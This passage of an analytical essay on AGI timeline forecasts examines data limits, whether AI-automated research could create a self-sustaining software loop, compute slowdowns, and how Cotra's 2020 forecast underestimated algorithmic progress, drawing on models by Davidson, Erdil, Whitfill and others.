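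So far these substitutes have worked best where a computer can check the answer, which fits the results in mathematics described earlier. Results elsewhere are more mixed. Rane said that models carry over some of what they learn to unfamiliar tasks but that there are "fundamental limitations". Andrew Ho, who left OpenAI to sell training data, thinks that most economically important skills barely appear in existing datasets. According to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher bets $100 billion will flow into training data*, he expects laboratories to spend more than $100 billion on collecting data on these skills, and he points to complex analyses in bioinformatics, where OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeds about 30% of the time. Ho has a commercial interest in this conclusion, and a single success rate can't show whether the model lacks data or is not capable enough yet.

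In *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), Greenblatt argues that better RL environments are already part of the trend in AI progress, because steady progress has always consisted of one hard-won improvement after another. He was answering people who expected good environments to cause a sudden jump, but the argument works equally well against people who expect a sudden drop when text runs out. It gives forecasters who extrapolate AI capabilities a reason not to move their dates later because of data limits, but those who extrapolate compute still need a reason to think that a FLOP spent on the new kinds of data improves AI systems as much as a FLOP spent on text.

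### What about tasks that take months in the real world?

Even an unlimited supply of text would leave out much of what professionals learn on the job. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), Ege Erdil, who worked on AI forecasts at Epoch AI, gave a median of about 20 years for the full automation of remote work and about a 30% chance that it would happen within ten years. That target is close to AGI but not identical, because it covers only jobs that people can do from home.

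Erdil arrived at 20 years by extrapolating the revenue of the chipmaker Nvidia, which gave seven or eight years, and then lengthening that estimate because such rapid growth usually slows. He cites the need for real-world data and for compute to run experiments as reasons to doubt that AI could speed up its own development enough to shorten the wait. Solving the data problem would therefore weaken his case against a sudden acceleration but leave the rest of his forecast unchanged. He also co-founded Mechanize, which builds practice environments for AI systems, so he evidently thinks that people can supply some of the missing data.

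Tom Reed, formerly a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, makes a stronger version of the data argument. In *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence*, he argues that nobody gets good at most things without practice, and that AI companies have nothing for their models to practise on. More efficient learning would not help, because in most cases the data does not exist. He told Transformer that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, developers would need months of recordings, their first attempt would fail, and they would still have to learn how to use such material. He thinks such frictions could lengthen the process by several years.

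Long tasks are hard to train on even in a simulation. Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a model to succeed in at least 2 or 3% of its attempts at a task, since a model that always fails gets no signal about what works. If a task has 100 steps and one mistake ruins it, a 2% success rate requires the model to get each step right about 96% of the time. With 1,000 steps, it needs 99.6%. Graders can give credit for partial success and models can correct their own mistakes, so the accuracy needed per step is lower in practice, but it still rises with the length of the task.

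Cotra's horizon was meant to capture this difficulty, but it measures the difficulty in FLOP, as if developers could generate experience as fast as their chips allow. Some experience can only be gathered in real time. A thousand copies of an AI system could each run a small business for a year and give developers a thousand results. But if the system needed ten successive year-long rounds of trying, failing and adjusting, that would take ten years, however many copies ran. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a published conversation with the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, Cotra summarises Narayanan's version of the point, which is that developers have to wait for the data and the public may not want to be the test subjects.

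The need for slow feedback is a better reason to expect a later date than the exhaustion of text, though its strength depends on how much of a professional's skill requires such feedback. Reed's argument is also about superintelligence in every field, whereas AGI only has to match professionals, who already exist and whose work companies can record. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* makes the same distinction, arguing that existing methods rely on human expertise for data quality, and that this source runs out only above human level.

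### People learn from much less

A person who hears and reads 30,000 words a day takes in about 440 million tokens by the age of 32. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, some 34,000 times as many. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours of practice, while Waymo's cars needed many orders of magnitude more. Davidson, now at the research group Forethought, infers that far more efficient ways of learning are possible. He told Transformer that "the market economy will find a way," and he expects laboratories to find these methods quickly.

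If he is right, data limits could even bring AGI forward. Cotra's training compute is proportional to the number of data points, so a method that needed a thousandth of the data and the same compute per data point would cut the requirement by three OOMs, or nearly three years of growth at the recent rate. But methods that save data often use more compute per data point. Xu and colleagues improved their models by also training them on copies of the text with random words hidden, which gave the same benefit as 1.3 times as much text but took extra computation at every step. Rewriting text also takes compute. Methods like these make up for scarce data by using more FLOP, so they leave the compute date unchanged or make it later.

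Humans show that efficient learning is possible, but not when researchers will find a way for machines to do it. A commenter on *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* pointed out that nearly all published research took unlimited data for granted, so a few years of deliberate effort might get round the shortage, at least until 2030. Xu and colleagues offer some support for this. In one of their models, a much stronger penalty on large parameters, an old and simple technique, reduced the prediction error on unseen text from 3.88 to 3.42. On the other hand, developers of self-driving cars have had strong reasons to use less data since 2009, when Google started the project that became Waymo. Despite having money and talented researchers, they still have not matched a teenager's efficiency in learning to drive.

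The teenager also has a head start. By 16, a person has spent over 90,000 waking hours watching things move and learning to control a body, and was born with a brain that evolution had already shaped. If evolution's trials count as training data, people learn quickly only after training on an enormous dataset, so their speed doesn't show that a system could do the same from scratch. Since the genome has room for little more than a way of learning, that method might be simple enough for researchers to find, but even a simple method could take a long time to discover.

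A language model has a head start too, since its training on text is somewhat like evolution and childhood for a person. It is therefore fairer to compare the teenager's 20 hours with the number of examples a trained model needs to learn a new job. If that number is falling, laboratories are closing the gap without having to discover how the brain learns so quickly.

### Which observations would settle the question?

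The cost of teaching a model each additional skill would help show whether data limits are delaying AGI. Total spending on data will not settle the question, because both sides expect it to rise. If a laboratory that has already trained a model in accounting and law must pay just as much to add engineering, the limits are delaying AGI, and the length of the delay depends on how many skills remain and how fast experts can build tasks for them. If each new field takes fewer examples than the last, the limits have only changed what researchers work on.

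The other thing to watch is how well models do work that nobody has turned into a training environment. If models keep improving on checkable problems through 2028 and beyond but barely improve at months-long projects in ordinary organisations, Erdil and Reed would have strong evidence for their view. The evidence would be especially strong if models got better at those projects only after companies had recorded people doing them. If models trained mostly on short or simulated tasks began to complete such projects at the first attempt, a forecaster could stop treating real-world data as a separate requirement.

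## If research is the bottleneck, will AI doing research remove it?

Working around a shortage of data takes research, as does every other improvement in algorithms. Cotra assumes that algorithms improve on a fixed schedule and doesn't model the research effort this takes. Critics object that progress depends on research as well as compute, and that research gets harder as the easy discoveries run out. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, firms have needed more and more research effort to keep improving at a steady rate. If the supply of AI researchers cannot keep up, algorithmic progress will slow and AGI will arrive later.

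One reply to this objection is that AI can do the research itself. Developers could then add researchers by running more copies of a model, and AGI would come sooner. The opposing reply is that researchers test ideas by training models, which takes compute. A million AI researchers would have to share the chips that a thousand people share now, so progress would still depend on how fast companies can buy chips.

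### When does a software loop sustain itself?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Let A be algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability, and let R be research effort. In its simplest form, and leaving out a constant, the model is

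growth rate of A = R^λ ÷ A^β

The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers get in each other's way, and β measures how much harder each improvement is than the one before. If research effort grows at a steady rate, A eventually grows λ ÷ β times as fast as research effort. This ratio is the return to research.

If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and doubling efficiency lets those chips run twice as many AI researchers, then R rises in proportion to A. The growth rate of A becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). Progress therefore speeds up if the return to research is above 1, but if the return is below 1 it slows down even though AI does all the research.

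For example, take λ = 1 and suppose that the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months. With a return of 2, the next doublings take 8.5, 6 and 4.2 months, and the formula implies infinitely many doublings within 41 months, so some physical limit would have to end the process. With a return of 0.5, the next doublings take 24 and 48 months. In this model, an intelligence explosion happens only if the return is high enough, whereas the mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that there would "unquestionably" be one once machines could design better machines.

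New models are smarter than old ones as well as cheaper to run, so Cunningham and colleagues use a more general condition. The loop sustains itself if the product of three numbers is above 1: the return to research, the percentage by which research effort rises when AI becomes 1% more capable, and the percentage by which capability rises when algorithms become 1% more efficient.

A loop that meets the condition today may not meet it for long. Suppose that training a model takes two steps that use equal amounts of compute, and that AI can improve only one of them. If AI cuts the compute for that step by a factor of a thousand, the whole process still needs about half as much compute as before, a saving of only 0.3 OOMs. Cunningham and colleagues call such temporary speedups growth spurts. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making a finished model run faster,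 and least with designing new architectures.

They also separate the narrow ability to improve algorithms from the broad abilities that the rest of the economy uses. Only the narrow ability feeds the loop, so AI could become very good at software and mathematics while improving slowly at messier work. Since AGI has to do both, even a self-sustaining loop might not produce it quickly.

### Why a smaller FLOP gap can make AGI later or earlier

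Davidson's model includes a loop of this kind, together with growing budgets for compute. In the model, a smaller FLOP gap, meaning less distance between automating 20% of cognitive tasks and automating all of them, usually makes AGI arrive later. This confuses many readers, who expect a smaller gap to bring AGI sooner.

The reason is that AI starts to speed up research at around the 20% mark. Let D be the distance in OOMs from today's effective compute to the AGI requirement, and G the size of the gap. If effective compute grows by h OOMs a year before the 20% mark and by a OOMs a year after it, then

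years to AGI = (D − G) ÷ h + G ÷ a

If D stays the same, a smaller G puts the 20% mark closer to AGI and further from today. Developers then spend more of the journey without AI's help. But a forecaster might instead know how much today's AI can automate, and so have a good idea of the distance M to the 20% mark. In that case

years to AGI = M ÷ h + G ÷ a

and a smaller gap brings AGI closer. The table uses growth of 0.5 OOMs a year without AI's help and 1 OOM a year with it.

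| FLOP gap | AGI requirement fixed at 10 OOMs away | 20% mark fixed at 6 OOMs away |
|---|---|---|
| 2 OOMs | 18 years | 14 years |
| 4 OOMs | 16 years | 16 years |
| 6 OOMs | 14 years | 18 years |

The two columns run in opposite directions only because the forecaster holds a different quantity fixed in each. The first column's approach was natural in 2023, when Davidson took his AGI requirement from Cotra's anchors and AI automated very little. The second suits a forecaster who can observe what AI already does at work. The dates in the first column differ because AI speeds up research. Without that speedup, AGI would be 20 years away for every size of gap.

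A critic who read the model's code found that the gap also affects the tasks that AI automates first. Davidson spaced the requirements for different shares of tasks evenly around the gap, so a wider gap between 20% and 100% also widens the spacing below 20%. When the critic raised the AGI requirement from 10³⁶ to 10³⁹ FLOP and left the 20% mark at 10³², the requirement for automating 5% of tasks fell by a factor of about 12. In the model, investors put much more money into AI once it automates 6% of tasks, and the higher AGI requirement made that happen about 2.5 years sooner.

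The critic then rewrote the code so that the early tasks no longer depended on the gap, and tested the opposite case, in which a clever trick takes AI from 20% of tasks to all of them with no extra compute. This made AGI arrive a little over a year earlier in Davidson's version and 3.4 years earlier in the rewritten version. With the 20% mark fixed, AGI comes earlier in both versions, but a programming choice that few users would notice changes the size of the effect by more than two years.

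Davidson concluded from his model that, for a given AGI requirement, a slower transition from 20% to 100% means earlier AGI. The critic replied that this holds only if whatever slows the transition does not affect the rest of the model. If tasks are hard to automate because AI cannot easily take over from people, AI will also help less with research, so the transition will be slower and AGI will arrive later.

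### Kannegieter's arguments for later dates

In 2023 Trent Kannegieter reviewed Davidson's model and gave five reasons to expect later dates. He accepted the loop but argued that several things would weaken it, including the quality of training data and the inability of 2020's models to reason abstractly, however much compute they had. His evidence on abstract reasoning included the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of visual puzzles on which the best program of late 2023 scored 31% and people averaged 84%. In *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026), the ARC Prize Foundation reported a score of 97.5% on the first version of that benchmark, so this evidence no longer supports a delay.

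Kannegieter's argument about research concerns the parallelisation penalty, λ in the formula above. Davidson set λ to 0.7, so doubling the number of researchers multiplies their output by 1.6. Kannegieter thought 0.7 was far too high. He cited a study of machine learning research that estimated λ at between 0.02 and 0.13, and added that companies and countries racing each other duplicate a lot of work. At 0.1, a thousand times as many researchers produce only twice as much, compared with 126 times as much at 0.7.

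With the model's best-guess settings, changing the penalty from 0.7 to 0.1 delayed full automation from 2040 to 2045. One commenter found that the same change caused a two-year delay with aggressive settings and a three-year delay with the commenter's own settings. Kannegieter pointed out that the model reaches full automation in 2027 with the aggressive settings, so a delay has little time to build up, and that conservative settings make the delay longer. The penalty therefore has the least effect on the forecasts of people who already expect AGI soon.

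Five years is a small delay, given that the lower penalty divides the return to research by seven, which would stop almost any software loop. But developers in the model also gain effective compute by spending more, so they would get there eventually even if AI researchers contributed little.

Commenters also doubted that the penalty applies to AI as it does to people. One imagined a system that does all the coding, which is half the work in the example. Each researcher would then go twice as fast, with no extra crowding because nobody new had joined the field. Another noted that copies of a model can share what they learn almost instantly, which makes them more like one very large researcher than many small ones. These replies are plausible, but neither is supported by a measurement, and a thousand copies of one model might also have the same ideas and run the same experiments.

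Kannegieter's fourth argument was that automation would add less to economic output than Davidson assumed, leaving less money for research and chips. For example, a bank might pay a trader $100,000 a year to bring in $150,000, when a program could bring in $140,000 for no salary. The bank would gain $90,000 by replacing the trader, but output would fall by $10,000 unless the trader found other productive work. Companies can profit from automating a job long before a machine does it better than a person.

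His last argument was that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's leading-edge chips, would set chip production back by about 20 months. Forecasters on Metaculus at the time gave a 40% chance of a full-scale invasion by 2035. Together, these figures add eight months to the average forecast but barely move the median, because an invasion is less likely than not.

### What if research needs compute?

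Erdil doubts a software loop mainly because AI research needs compute for experiments as well as thought. If AI increased the amount of thinking by many orders of magnitude while the number of chips barely changed, he expects the shortage of chips would soon stop the acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its 2024 research compute for the final training of the models it released, and the rest for experiments and other runs.

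Erdil also argues that many software innovations work only at large scale, so researchers cannot discover them on small models. A reviewer of Davidson's report made a related point, citing results published in 2021 in which the advantage of transformers over LSTMs, an older kind of network, grew with the size of the training run. If the pattern continues, switching from an LSTM to a transformer is equivalent to having about ten times as much compute at 10²⁴ FLOP and about 1,400 times as much at 10³⁶. The reviewer concluded that Davidson's model underestimates algorithmic progress, which would make AGI earlier. Erdil draws the opposite lesson, because innovations that need scale help little if compute stops growing. The reviewer could be right while compute keeps growing and Erdil once it stops.

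Erdil gives a 10% chance that a software-only acceleration will happen within a decade, meaning at least a few months of algorithmic progress at ten times the normal pace while the stock of compute no more than doubles. He calls his arguments against it "not very strong" and thinks that if they fail, such an acceleration is about as likely as not.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, turned the same intuition into a forecast. They predict the time horizon, a measure devised by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that it completes half the time. METR had found that horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Whitfill and colleagues assume that the horizon depends on effective compute and that algorithms improve only through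 experiments:

growth of horizon = γ × (growth of training compute + growth of algorithmic efficiency)

growth of algorithmic efficiency = (λ ÷ β) × growth of experimental compute

If companies increase both kinds of compute at the same rate, the horizon's growth is proportional to compute's growth, so halving compute's growth halves the horizon's.

They tested one piece of this on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share the same algorithms and differ mainly in size. Within each family, every tenfold increase in training compute multiplied the horizon by about 2.8, over roughly four orders of magnitude. The fit was good, but they did not consider two families decisive, and the gains seemed to level off slightly for the largest models.

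If compute follows OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028, AI reaches a one-month time horizon at a 50% success rate in 2033 instead of 2029. At an 80% success rate, the one-month horizon arrives seven years later than the old trend implies. The delays are longer for harder targets because developers reach the easier ones before the slowdown begins. If larger models also bring diminishing returns, even a one-week horizon is delayed by seven years instead of two.

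Whitfill and colleagues state that their model assumes there is no software loop, so it cannot be evidence against one. In an appendix they add research labour to the model, giving labour about two thirds of the weight and compute one third. Halving the growth of compute then cuts the growth of the horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. But they counted only human staff, which had been growing 1.6-fold a year at OpenAI. With the same weights, and with compute that had been quadrupling every year, research labour would have to grow almost sevenfold a year to cancel the slowdown. AI might make that growth possible, though hiring people could not.

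The same weights also imply that a loop would be hard to sustain on a fixed number of chips. Whitfill and colleagues use a return to research of 0.95, of which labour accounts for 0.67 × 0.95, or 0.64. Because this is below 1, more copies of the same AI researcher would not sustain the loop, though smarter ones might.

### Why compute might slow down

Epoch AI argued in 2025 that compute would soon grow more slowly, because larger projects take longer to pay off. A company can rent a few hundred GPUs within days, but buying tens of thousands takes about half a year, and building a data centre takes one to two years. An order worth $300 billion would require new chip factories, which take four to five years to build. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore adds about a year between planning a project and using it. Investors want to see returns before they pay for the next step, so they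 must wait longer each time. Epoch estimates that OpenAI would have had a trillion-dollar stock of compute by about 2030 on the old trend, but that longer lead times will delay this until about 2035.

xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, when one to two years is more typical. Governments could also speed up construction if they wanted to, and companies can keep increasing the size of training runs for a year or two by moving chips from other work. However, Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

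How much a slowdown delays AGI depends on how much of the wait is left when it begins. The table assumes that effective compute grows at the earlier rate of 1.03 OOMs a year, with 0.4 from algorithms, until the growth of physical compute halves at the start of 2029. It shows how three forecasts change if algorithmic progress halves too, as Whitfill and colleagues assume, and if it continues at the old rate.

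| AGI date with no slowdown | Algorithms slow down with compute | Algorithms keep their old pace |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2030 | Start of 2031 | Mid-2030 |
| Start of 2032 | Start of 2035 | Spring 2033 |
| Start of 2042 | Start of 2055 | Autumn 2047 |

Someone who thinks compute drives all AI progress should therefore expect rapid progress and an early AGI date while spending booms, but a long wait if AGI has not arrived by the time spending slows. Their forecast should be more extreme than that of someone who gives ideas some independent weight, with a peak in the next few years and a long tail after it.

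The date implied by Erdil's own estimate depends heavily on how fast AI computing capacity grows. He expects AI to overtake human work in economic importance roughly when the world's AI chips perform more operations per second than all human brains together. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each, eight billion brains perform 8 × 10²⁴. Nvidia's data centre chips could perform about 4 × 10²¹ at the end of 2024, about 2,000 times less. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that global AI computing capacity grows 3.3 times a year. At that rate, the chips would match human brains in 2031. At 1.5 times a year, they would do so in 2043, close to Erdil's 20-year median.

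Erdil still expects a rapid acceleration, but only after AI has automated much of the economy, when the whole world can build more chips and collect more data. Cunningham and colleagues include such loops in their larger model. More capable AI earns more money, which buys more compute, which produces more capable AI. These loops are slower than a software loop, but they relieve the shortage that would stop it.

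### How strong was the loop in 2026?

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated whether the software loop already sustains itself. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They set the return to research at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs had both been tripling each year. A tenfold increase in effective compute adds about 15 points to the index. They calculated from these numbers that the loop sustains itself if one additional point makes AI research at least 15% more productive.

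They then estimated the actual figure. In a 2026 survey, engineers at Anthropic reported that AI made them four times as productive. The company's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its model from early 2025, when AI gave engineers little or no measurable help. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. Engineers would have needed roughly a tenfold gain to meet the condition.

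The margin is smaller than it looks, because estimates of algorithmic progress differ widely. The next table shows the threshold for several estimates in the paper, still assuming that research inputs triple each year.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Productivity gain needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times (pretraining, small models) | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5 times (pretraining, frontier models) | 0.83 | 18% |
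| 3 times (their choice) | 1 | 15% |
| 3.5 times (all stages of training) | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10 times (all stages of training, highest estimate) | 2.10 | 7% |

With the highest estimate, a gain of 9% a point would already be enough. But research inputs may be growing faster than the calculation assumes. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. If efficiency improved tenfold only because companies put in far more effort, the return is lower and the threshold higher. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain from each point to keep rising. If the whole fourfold gain came in the last eight of the 16 points, recent models have added almost 20% a point, which is above their threshold.

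The fourfold figure is self-reported, and they think it is probably too high. Technical workers in METR's survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Anthropic also said that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated from this that coding agents at least doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, assuming that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. Others at METR disagree. A doubling over 16 points would be about 4% a point, below every threshold in the table.

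OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents succeeded on 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The agents did best at monitoring training runs (79%) and worst at writing the code that runs finished models (25%). Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026) notes OpenAI's warning that changes in which tasks researchers choose to hand over may explain part of the increase.

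A survey in the same report allows a rough check on claims of large gains. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. With the weights that Whitfill and colleagues used, losing 30% of compute cuts research by about 11%, and losing 40% of staff cuts it by about 29%. The answers therefore imply that researchers value the agents as a 1.1- to 1.4-fold gain in research. Answers to hypothetical questions are unreliable, and researchers may not have thought through what they would lose, but the gain these answers imply is far below fourfold.

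Faster coding and monitoring may not produce new ideas. OpenAI's pretraining researchers told the company that people had come up with all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, and that AI had helped implement them. Infobae reports that some of these researchers developed ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said his own idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers working on later stages of training still credited people with every idea they named.

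Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested whether agents could match the gains from a recent training method that their models had never seen. The method, published earlier that year, lets a model teach itself from its past mistakes. The best attempts achieved 15% of its gains, although the agents used thousands of dollars' worth of GPU time on experiments. This early version of the test covers only one discovery, and people also fail at most of what they try, so a low score is weak evidence about what thousands of agents might find in a year.

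METR provides the strongest evidence that AI is already speeding up progress. Its researchers spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic, with access to confidential research, interviews and results from unreleased models. According to Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială începe să-și accelereze propria dezvoltare*, they found that the abilities of Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. They attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI, though they called that figure uncertain. They were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. They found no conclusive evidence of a major obstacle in the coming year, but said AI could not yet make very significant contributions to the core stages of training entirely on its own.

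These findings count against a strict version of the model by Whitfill and colleagues, in which capabilities speed up only when compute does. Growth in experimental compute might still explain part of the change, as might a new method. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and traced it to reasoning models, which use chain of thought. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* calculates that horizons have been growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It predicts that the pace will fall back in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning uses a sizeable share of compute and that share can no longer keep growing. The acceleration would then be temporary and the result of human work, and forecasts that extrapolated it would be too early.

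A speed-up can change a forecast even if it does not sustain itself. If developers would have reached AGI at the start of 2032 at the old pace, but progress runs 1.9 times as fast from the start of 2027, they get there in the summer of 2029, even if the pace never increases again. The condition that Cunningham and colleagues test determines whether progress would keep accelerating with no growth in human labour or compute. For someone who expects AGI within about five years, a constant speed-up of this size matters more than whether that condition holds.

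Having agents run experiments matters less if AGI needs a new idea of the kind discussed earlier. Agents will help people test ideas sooner, but they will help people find the new idea sooner only to the extent that a lack of time or labor was holding them back. Otherwise the agents would have to come up with the idea themselves, and the evidence so far on whether they can is one low score and a few conversations with Codex.

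## Which way have the forecasts been wrong since 2020?

Nobody has built AGI, so the median date in Cotra's 2020 report remains untested, but forecasters can compare her assumptions about chips, budgets and algorithms with what has happened since. Scott Alexander did this for Astral Codex Ten in February 2026. He credits Cotra with foreseeing the present boom and with being right on most of the points her critics attacked. He also thinks that a median in the 2050s is no longer plausible, and notes that Cotra had moved her own to 2040 by 2022. He attributes most of the error to her estimate of how fast algorithms improve.

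### How one paper slowed the forecast

Cotra's forecast of physical compute was very accurate. Her figures for chip prices and spending imply that the largest training run of 2025 would use 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, released that year, took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

She forecast much too little progress in algorithms. She expected them to become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, but Epoch's measurements, which Alexander uses, show about 3 times. Over five years those rates compound to factors of about 3.7 and 243, so by 2025 better algorithms had multiplied effective compute by about 65 times as much as she had forecast.

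Cotra took her figure mainly from Hernandez and Brown's study of image classifiers. The best model of 2019 needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet, a 2012 network, to reach the same accuracy. The computation needed had therefore halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of about 1.7 times a year. Cotra found some support for this rate elsewhere. The time that commercial software took to solve a standard set of optimisation problems on the same hardware halved every 13 months between 1996 and 2017. A colleague who knew Katja Grace's 2013 survey of six other fields thought it implied halvings every 13 to 36 months.

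Cotra then assumed a slower rate of one halving every two to three and a half years, partly because a transformative system might need separate advances in vision, language and motor control.

The choice of task contributed more to the error than this adjustment did. On a logarithmic scale, the adjustment from 1.7 to 1.3 times a year accounts for about 30% of the error, and the gap between 1.7 and 3 accounts for the other 70%. Alexander explains that measured algorithmic progress can vary tenfold with the difficulty of the task. Matching AlexNet was easy, and researchers had already found most of the savings there, but they still had a lot of room to improve at the frontier.

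On Cotra's schedule for prices, budgets and algorithms, effective compute grows by 12 OOMs between 2020 and about 2045. If only the rate of algorithmic progress changes, from 1.3x to 3x a year, effective compute grows that much by 2033.

Analysts also disagree about how fast the old models expected effective compute to grow. Alexander says Cotra and Davidson expected it to grow 3.6 times a year. He relies on John Crox's 2025 re-run of Davidson's model, but Crox gives a figure of 2.5, based on the default settings of the model's interactive version. In those settings, the world economy grows 3% a year, the share of it spent on chips grows 19% a year, and the share of AI computing devoted to training grows 55% a year. Together these raise physical compute 1.9 times a year, and better software and slightly better chips bring the total to about 2.5.

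Alexander's figure covers both reports, and growth in Cotra's is not constant. Her budget projections imply growth of about 7 times a year until 2025 and 2.5 times a year afterwards, so the average depends on the years it covers. His 3.6 also matches Epoch's measurement of physical compute alone, so it may be a mistake. Either way, Cotra's forecast differs from an extrapolation of recent growth mostly after 2025. If spending slows around 2028, as Epoch expects, she will have been partly right about the slowdown.

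Yudkowsky reopened the argument in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025), accusing Open Philanthropy of letting bad timelines guide its funding. One person replied that Cotra's date was indeed too late, but mainly because she had left out AI that speeds up research before transformative AI arrives. Davidson's report had added this, and someone who worked on his model said its basic argument was already in a spreadsheet in December 2021, a year before ChatGPT.

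Alexander does not think automated research explains why algorithms beat the forecast between 2020 and 2025, because AI had barely begun to improve itself. Automated research could still shorten the time left until full automation, but probably not by much. In Crox's main scenario, AI's help with research brings full automation forward by only one or two years.

### How fast do algorithms improve?

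Newer estimates of algorithmic progress are higher than Cotra's, but they differ from one another. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites a 2024 estimate of 2.83 times a year for language models, or a doubling every eight months. Whitfill and colleagues estimated about 3.5 times a year from METR's time horizons. They worked out how much horizons grow when developers use more compute with the same algorithms, subtracted that from the total growth, and attributed the rest to algorithms. Their estimate includes the later stages of training, which the 2024 estimate leaves out, but it relies on only two families of open models.

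Comparing similar models is a more direct check. According to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after Grok 4 and trained it with about a fifth of the compute, yet it performed about as well. One pair can't give a yearly rate, because the compute gap also reflects the two companies' difference in skill.

The table shows when effective compute would have grown by 12 OOMs since 2020, assuming physical compute grows 3.6-fold a year and using the range of estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collected.

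| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Yearly growth of effective compute | 12 OOMs reached in |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times (Cotra) | 4.7 times | 2037 |
| 1.5 times (lowest recent estimate) | 5.4 times | 2036 |
| 2.5 times | 9 times | 2032 |
| 3 times (Alexander's figure, from Epoch) | 10.8 times | 2031 |
| 3.5 times (Whitfill and colleagues) | 12.6 times | 2030 |
| 10 times (highest recent estimate) | 36 times | 2027 |

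The recent estimates alone span nine years. The highest is probably more accurate for the present than for the whole period, because developers began putting large amounts of compute into reinforcement learning only around 2024.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* also questions whether algorithms improve at a steady yearly rate. Compute budgets for notable models have grown about 4.1 times a year, and many of the measured gains may come from that growth rather than from a steady supply of new ideas. If so, algorithmic progress will slow when compute spending does, and the rate of 3 times a year will not hold. Crox also cautions that some measured gains come from tuning a single model and do not carry over to the next.

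### What happens when Davidson's model gets new numbers?

Crox changed two inputs to Davidson's model, first separately and then together. The model estimates the date of full economic automation, when AI could do, at a competitive price, all the work people were paid for in 2020. This is harder to reach than AGI because it includes physical work.

| Inputs | Full automation |
|---|---|
| Davidson's original settings | 2040 |
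| New growth rates only | Late 2034 |
| New estimate of current automation only | 2032 |
| Both changes | Late 2028 |
| Average of Crox's three scenarios | About 2030 |

He used Epoch's growth rates, in which physical training compute grows four to five times a year and algorithms improve threefold. Algorithmic progress in the model comes from research inputs, so he had to raise their growth to 2.4 times a year. He kept Davidson's return to research of 1.25, which gives the threefold improvement because 2.4^1.25 is about 3.

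The other change lowered the compute requirement for full automation from about 10³⁶ FLOP, which Davidson had assumed, to 2 × 10³² FLOP. Crox started from the AI of late 2024, such as OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. He guessed that these systems could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks and embodied about 10²⁷ FLOP of effective compute, measured against 2022 algorithms. Davidson's best guess was that going from 1% of tasks to all of them takes six OOMs of compute. Starting from 10²⁷ FLOP at 2.5% leaves about 5.3 OOMs to go.

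The new growth rates alone bring the date forward by about five years, and the new, lower requirement alone by eight. Together they bring it forward by only eleven, because a lower requirement makes less difference when compute grows faster.

Epoch's growth rates alone bring the date in Davidson's model only to late 2034, so Alexander overstates their effect when he reports that the model gives 2030 with Epoch's numbers. The rest of the shift to 2030 depends on the 2.5%, which Crox himself calls the more debatable change. His main evidence was a METR test in which the best models of late 2024 did as well at research engineering as people who had worked for about four hours, and there is no standard way to convert such a score into a share of tasks.

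The 2030 date is also an average of three scenarios that Crox built in a spreadsheet instead of running the interactive model:

- **Central (2027 to 2028).** AI automates 2.5% of research tasks in 2024, the gap from 1% to 100% is six OOMs, and growth slows gradually.
- **Aggressive (2026).** AI automates 10% of research tasks in 2024, the gap is 4.5 OOMs, and growth does not slow.
- **Conservative (2035).** AI automates 1% of research tasks in 2024, the gap is eight OOMs, and growth in both hardware and algorithms falls to 1.5 times a year.

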